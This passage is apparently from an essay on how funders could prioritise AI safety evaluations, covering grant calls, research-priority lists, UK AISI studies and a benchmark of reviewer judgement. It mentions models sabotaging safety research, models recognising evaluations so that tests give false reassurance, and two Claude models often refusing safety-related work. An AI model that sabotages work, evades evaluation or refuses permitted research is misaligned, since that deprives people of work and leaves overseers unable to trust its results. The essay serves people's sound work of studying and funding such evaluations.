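Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) called for proposals on capability evaluations in early 2025. It expected to grant $200,000 to $5 million to projects lasting six months to two years. The call covered harder tests of dangerous abilities, a better understanding of how capabilities develop and can be measured, and better access to models for outside evaluators.

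The funder required new tests to concern AI agents and a plausible route to a global catastrophe. It was particularly interested in agents' ability to do AI research, carry out cyberattacks, adapt to unfamiliar adversarial environments and undermine human oversight. It preferred tests of the hardest steps in a harmful plan, and expected that these would often take leading human experts days or more.

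The call was also for tests that could "rule in" a risk, where a high score would be compelling evidence that a system could cause serious harm. Many existing tests could only rule a risk out. In the worked example, ruling a risk in matters most when a precaution is too expensive to take by default, because only a result that raises the estimated risk can then change the decision. The call also connects its tests to real decisions through if-then commitments.

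Some of the research questions in the call come close to value-of-information analysis. For example, the funder asked whether cheap evaluations could show when an expensive one is worth running. But it set its priorities by criteria and judgement, and published no value-of-information calculation with them. The funder had a separate call for technical safety research, so this call's focus on capabilities doesn't show that it considered propensities less important.

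*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Singapore AISI, 2026), the successor to the 2025 *Singapore Consensus*, used a consensus process to identify international priorities. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed. The paper draws on the International AI Safety Report and other lists of research priorities, and was revised after several rounds of feedback.

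For loss of control, the 2026 priorities include evaluations that work even if a model recognises them, assessments of a model's ability and tendency to undermine human control, and ways to check whether the AI systems that developers use to supervise other AI are trustworthy. The contributors think better tests of dangerous capabilities could be critical within months. The chapter on risk assessment gives reasons for its priorities but doesn't estimate how much each line of research would change a decision, or compare that effect with the cost of the research.

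Agreement among so many experts is useful evidence that a problem is real, but weaker evidence about where to spend the next million dollars. A funder who can't afford everything on a long list of shared priorities can't tell from the list which item to drop.

The UK AI Security Institute evaluates both models' propensities and their capabilities. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, by Souly, Kirk and colleagues, tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI company. It found no confirmed sabotage, although two Claude models often refused to do safety-related work. UK AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) tested whether models could break into a simulated company network that had no deliberately planted weakness. Both Astra models succeeded with their cyber safeguards disabled.

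These two studies illustrate that a result can be informative without being enough to change a decision. The cyber result establishes that the models have a serious ability, which could justify an expensive precaution. Safely removing such a precaution would require much stronger evidence than the absence of confirmed sabotage. In its summaries of the two studies, the institute doesn't explain how it chose them over other possible projects or include a value-of-information calculation.

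### How well reviewers can judge proposals

If funders rely on expert judgement, it matters how good that judgement is. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) studied how far experienced AI safety researchers agree about which research proposals are better. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals from questions based mostly on real projects. Four researchers scored the proposals for each question from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores.

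Before the discussion, the researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, hardly more than chance. After the discussion, Baig and colleagues found 68% agreement, counting only judgements the researchers felt strongly confident about. Some disagreements were about whether a method would work, but others arose because somebody had misread a proposal. Letting reviewers talk before they score is therefore an easy improvement.

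For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points. Estimated agreement among experts on these pairs was 77%. The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, matched the experts' preferences on 60% of the pairs, with a margin of error of about 10 points. It matched them on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. That implies it got only about four of the 18 same-question pairs right, perhaps because models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered its question.

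Being good at other work doesn't guarantee good judgement here. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents but scored near chance. With so few pairs, the differences between models are uncertain, but none of these results supports letting models choose safety projects without human review.

Good judgement is most valuable when the proposals differ greatly in value. Suppose one proposal is worth 1 and another is worth 2. Choosing by coin toss gives an average value of 1.5, compared with 1.6 for someone who is right 60% of the time and 1.77 for someone who is right 77% of the time. If the better proposal is worth 10 instead, the averages are 5.5, 6.4 and 7.9.

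TASTE measures agreement with experts' preferences, and nobody has yet checked whether the proposals that experts prefer lead to more useful research. The 77% figure applies only to pairs on which the original reviewers felt confident and saw a clear difference, but funders often have to choose between proposals that are much closer.

### Invented inputs

People have to guess most of the inputs to a funding calculation. The result can look more precise than it is, and someone can use it to justify a project they already wanted to fund.

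This is a good reason to distrust a value such as 0.0083 L, but a funder may not need the exact value. To compare the two projects, the funder only needed to know whether the probability of feasibility was above 0.79, if the other inputs were right. Someone confident that the probability is between 0.85 and 0.99 doesn't have to choose a figure within that range. If the plausible range includes 0.79, the reviewers at least know that they should discuss this probability.

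Thresholds don't help if the model is wrong. In the earlier example, a route to catastrophe that the model had left out made Test A worthless, even though every estimate about the test stayed the same. This supports the advice of the health economist behind the 2022 survey that analysts should spend more time questioning the structure of their models. Calculating decision values under several models is a reasonable precaution, especially if the same project does well in most of them.

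### Questions that are hard to test

Calculations like these can also lead funders to favour whatever is easiest to measure. Certainty about scaling to disempowerment is worth 0.018 L at the 3% precaution, the same as certainty about alignment difficulty. But we can't run a test that settles how governments would respond to a system that was taking power. A project with only a 5% chance of settling that question would have an expected value of 0.0009 L, less than a third of the propensity project's.

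That may be the right ranking if the funder is making only one decision. But understanding better how institutions respond could inform decisions about many generations of AI, while a test may become obsolete within months. If the slower project informed five similar decisions and the propensity project only one, the slower project would be worth 0.0045 L and would rank first. Leaving out these later uses undervalues basic research.

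A low chance of success can also be a reason to run a small preliminary study. If $50,000 could show whether a $2 million project is feasible, the funder can spend that first and then decide whether to fund the project.

### False reassurance

Paying for an evaluation can make a catastrophe more likely. Without a test, the government in the worked example would take the precaution and remove the risk completely. With Test A, it drops the precaution 62% of the time and then faces a 1.7% risk, so the overall risk rises from zero to 1.0%. The test is still worth 0.0083 L because the government saves more on precautions than it expects to lose from the added risk. Someone who thinks L should be larger, or who objects to accepting any such risk to save money, would disagree.

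The result is worse if the government is wrong about the test. Suppose it believes it is using Test A, but models recognise the test and it performs no better than Test B. The chance of a clean result is then 86%, and the true total after one is 4.8%. By dropping the precaution, the government loses 0.015 L on average compared with never running the test, nearly twice what it hoped to gain. Singapore AISI's contributors warn that evaluations tend to underestimate worst-case risks, because the worst behaviour testers find is only a lower limit on what a model might do.

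A government that knew it was equally likely to be using either test would avoid this loss. A clean result would lower its estimate only to 3.5%, so it would keep the precaution and the test would be worth nothing. But finding out first which test it had would be worth 0.0042 L. Checking evaluations on models with known hidden aims can therefore be worth funding even when the evaluations are not yet good enough to act on.

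Regulators could also let a flag add precautions but never let a clean result remove them. This prevents false reassurance, but it makes tests worthless whenever the precaution is already in place. The rule suits expensive precautions that nobody would take by default. If the precaution costs 6% of L, for example, Test A's entire value of 0.018 L comes from the government taking the precaution after a flag.

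### Research that lowers the risk

Decision value counts only how a result changes what people do, but many projects also change the risk. Suppose the precaution costs 15% of L, so nobody takes it and learning about any single premise has no decision value. A project that makes alignment slightly easier, lowering the premise's probability from 0.40 to 0.38, reduces the total probability of catastrophe by 0.26 percentage points. That reduction is worth 0.0026 L even if we learn nothing new about the risk.

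The ranking can reverse with the 3% precaution. If the government takes the precaution anyway and it removes all the risk, a slight improvement in alignment adds nothing, but Test A is still worth 0.0083 L because it might show that the precaution is unnecessary. Funders therefore have to consider which precautions people are likely to take before dividing money between measuring a risk and reducing it.

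Many projects do both, as Huang and colleagues did when they used their scores to choose what to retrain. An evaluation of dangerous abilities can also increase the risk if developers start training their models to score well on it, and Open Philanthropy included ways to avoid this among the work it wanted to fund. To count these effects, a funder can add the expected change in risk to the project's decision value, without counting any benefit twice. For example, if a flag leads a developer to fix a model, that repair belongs in the decision value because the result made it possible.
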